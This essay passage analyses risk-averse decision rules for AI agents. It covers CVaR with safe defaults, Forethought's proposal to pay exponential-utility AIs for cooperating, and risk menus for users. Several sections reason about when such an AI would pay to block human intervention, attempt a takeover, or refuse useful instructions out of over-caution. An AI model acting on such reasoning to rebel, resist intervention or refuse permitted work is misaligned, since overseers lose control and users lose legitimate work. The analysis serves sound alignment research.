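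An agent that plans for the worst imaginable outcome may have no basis for choosing, since all its options can have the same value. Designers can give it one by declaring some option safe, such as waiting, shutting down, copying a base policy or asking a mentor. The agent will then tend to choose that option, even if it isn't safe.

A medical example shows how much depends on the default. A hospital's agent has to decide whether to give a patient a drug.

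| Patient's condition | Chance | Payoff without the drug | Payoff with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate unless treated | 10% | −100 | 0 |
| Allergic to the drug | 10% | 0 | −30 |
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The designers could measure payoffs by the patient's final health, as in this table, or by the change the agent makes compared with a default. The next table gives the 10% CVaR of each option on three such scales.

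| What the payoff measures | Without the drug | With the drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final health | −100 | −30 | Treat |
| Change compared with no treatment | 0 | −30 | Don't treat |
| Change compared with treatment | −100 | 0 | Treat |

All three agents satisfy every axiom of coherence. Cash additivity ensures that subtracting the same constant from every option's payoff does not change the ranking. But the payoff of a default is usually uncertain, and subtracting an uncertain amount can reverse the ranking. An agent that maximises expected payoff prefers treatment by 7 points on all three scales, so its ranking does not change.

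So the designers have to decide whether a harm the agent causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent. People disagree about this in medicine and law, and the axioms don't address it. Doing nothing is a sensible default for an agent that might delete files, but a poor one for an agent that monitors patients in intensive care.

### Caution as a motive for taking control

An agent can also reduce its risks by controlling more of the world. Suppose a project has the same odds and payoffs as Risky, yielding 20 if humans don't intervene and −100 if they do, which happens 5% of the time. An agent that maximises expected payoff would give up at most 6 points to make intervention impossible. An agent that uses the 10% CVaR would give up as much as 60, because it acts as though the chance of intervention were 50%.

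Forethought proposes AIs that have exponential utility and are paid to cooperate. It considers the worry that such an AI, which cares a great deal about avoiding catastrophe, might be motivated to attempt a takeover because success might let it prevent one. Forethought replies that the AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad, which it can do with the payment.

The example in its appendix involves an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar raises p by one. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of success, which would prevent the catastrophe. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving $394.

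| | Catastrophe without payment | Catastrophe with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The AI prefers to cooperate even though cooperating doubles the chance of a catastrophe. With exponential utility, a $394 payment makes a catastrophe about 51 times less bad, so a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe with the payment counts about as much as a 0.2% chance of one without it. Weighted this way, the total chance of a catastrophe under cooperation is just under 10%.

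The argument is valid, but it depends on assumptions that could easily fail. One is that payment is as likely in a catastrophe as in normal times. A war or financial collapse might well stop the payments or leave the AI with nothing to buy. If the chance of receiving and using the money falls to 30% in a catastrophe, cooperation carries a 14% chance of a catastrophe without payment, compared with 10% for rebellion. No salary would then be large enough to make the AI cooperate.

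The shape of the utility function for large losses matters just as much. Forethought's training gambles involve only gains. Suppose training produced the intended function for gains, but below zero the AI's utility fell in a straight line, with no change of slope at zero. This AI would still be risk-averse. In the example, it would rebel unless the payment were about $2,070, which is more than enough to offset the whole catastrophe. A catastrophe a million times larger would require a payment roughly a million times larger.

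In another appendix, Forethought considers a more ordinary kind of uncertainty. Small actions unpredictably affect how many paperclips the world will contain in the long run, and an AI in full control could prevent those fluctuations. Forethought calculates that this raises the necessary payment only from $392.95 to $393.18 when a successful rebellion is worth 1,000 paperclips. The increase is small because a payment of $394 outweighs even an unlimited prize, and fluctuations can't make a successful rebellion more attractive than that.

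In that calculation, the future is equally uncertain after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. If fluctuations are normally distributed and cooperation adds an independent source of them, a standard deviation of about 20 paperclips from that source is enough to make the AI rebel whatever the payment. If the promise were more credible, so that the AI was 90% sure of being paid, a large enough payment could still prevent rebellion with an additional standard deviation of almost 180. The future might instead be less predictable after a failed rebellion than after cooperation.

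Even if it doesn't rebel, a very risk-averse AI might refuse useful instructions because they slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought estimates how much extra risk such an AI would accept in return for payment. If the AI expects to receive and use its payment in a share s of catastrophes, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to about 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is 50% and 10 when s is 90%. When the original risk is tiny, an instruction could easily multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then obey only if s were above 99.9%. Forethought therefore advises against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare. It prefers an AI that is risk-averse and also follows instructions within limits.

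### Who should set the level?

An agent's caution also affects people who may want different amounts of it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or restricts the attitude, and users choose among tools with published track records.

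Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes an extreme bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client is cautious only as a strategy for having enough money, they have lost nothing. If they mind being exposed to the risk itself, the adviser has already done something they didn't want. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first attitude favours tools and the second favours proxy agents.

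Copying the user's attitude to risk is also hard. A client may dislike short-term losses and fear having too little at retirement, and these two kinds of caution call for different investments. Stated preferences are a weak guide, since people's answers about hypothetical gambles don't predict what they do with real ones. Some attitudes are unreasonable, and a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit.

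Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards menus and give an example from investment. The broker Charles Schwab publishes three portfolios' hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Annual return | Largest loss | Final value of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8.1% | 14.0% | $389,519 |
| Moderate | 9.4% | 32.3% | $676,126 |
| Aggressive | 10.0% | 44.4% | $892,028 |

A customer can see that caution costs money, since the conservative portfolio earned less than half as much as the aggressive one over 44 years. The broker also limits the choice by offering no portfolio that is all stocks or all bonds. The developer of the language model that takes α as an input could do something similar by fixing the range of α and letting the user choose within it.

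Buchak argues that a decision-maker who doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, or whose decision affects several people, should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. This would give developers a default, but they would still have to decide which attitudes are reasonable.

Letting users choose α from a menu does not protect bystanders. Suppose the 20 from Risky goes to the user and the loss of 100 falls on a stranger. The user's payoff is then a certain 20, so no setting of α will make an agent that considers only this payoff refuse. People at risk need a say in which losses the payoff includes and how cautiously the agent treats those losses.

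Users and developers can also disagree even when they use the same α. Suppose a thousand users each face the choice between Safe and Risky once. A user who applies the 10% CVaR to a single payoff prefers Safe, because Risky is worth −40. A developer who applies the 10% CVaR to the total for all users prefers Risky, which is worth about 12,500 against 10,000 for Safe. If the developer decides, about fifty users will lose 100.
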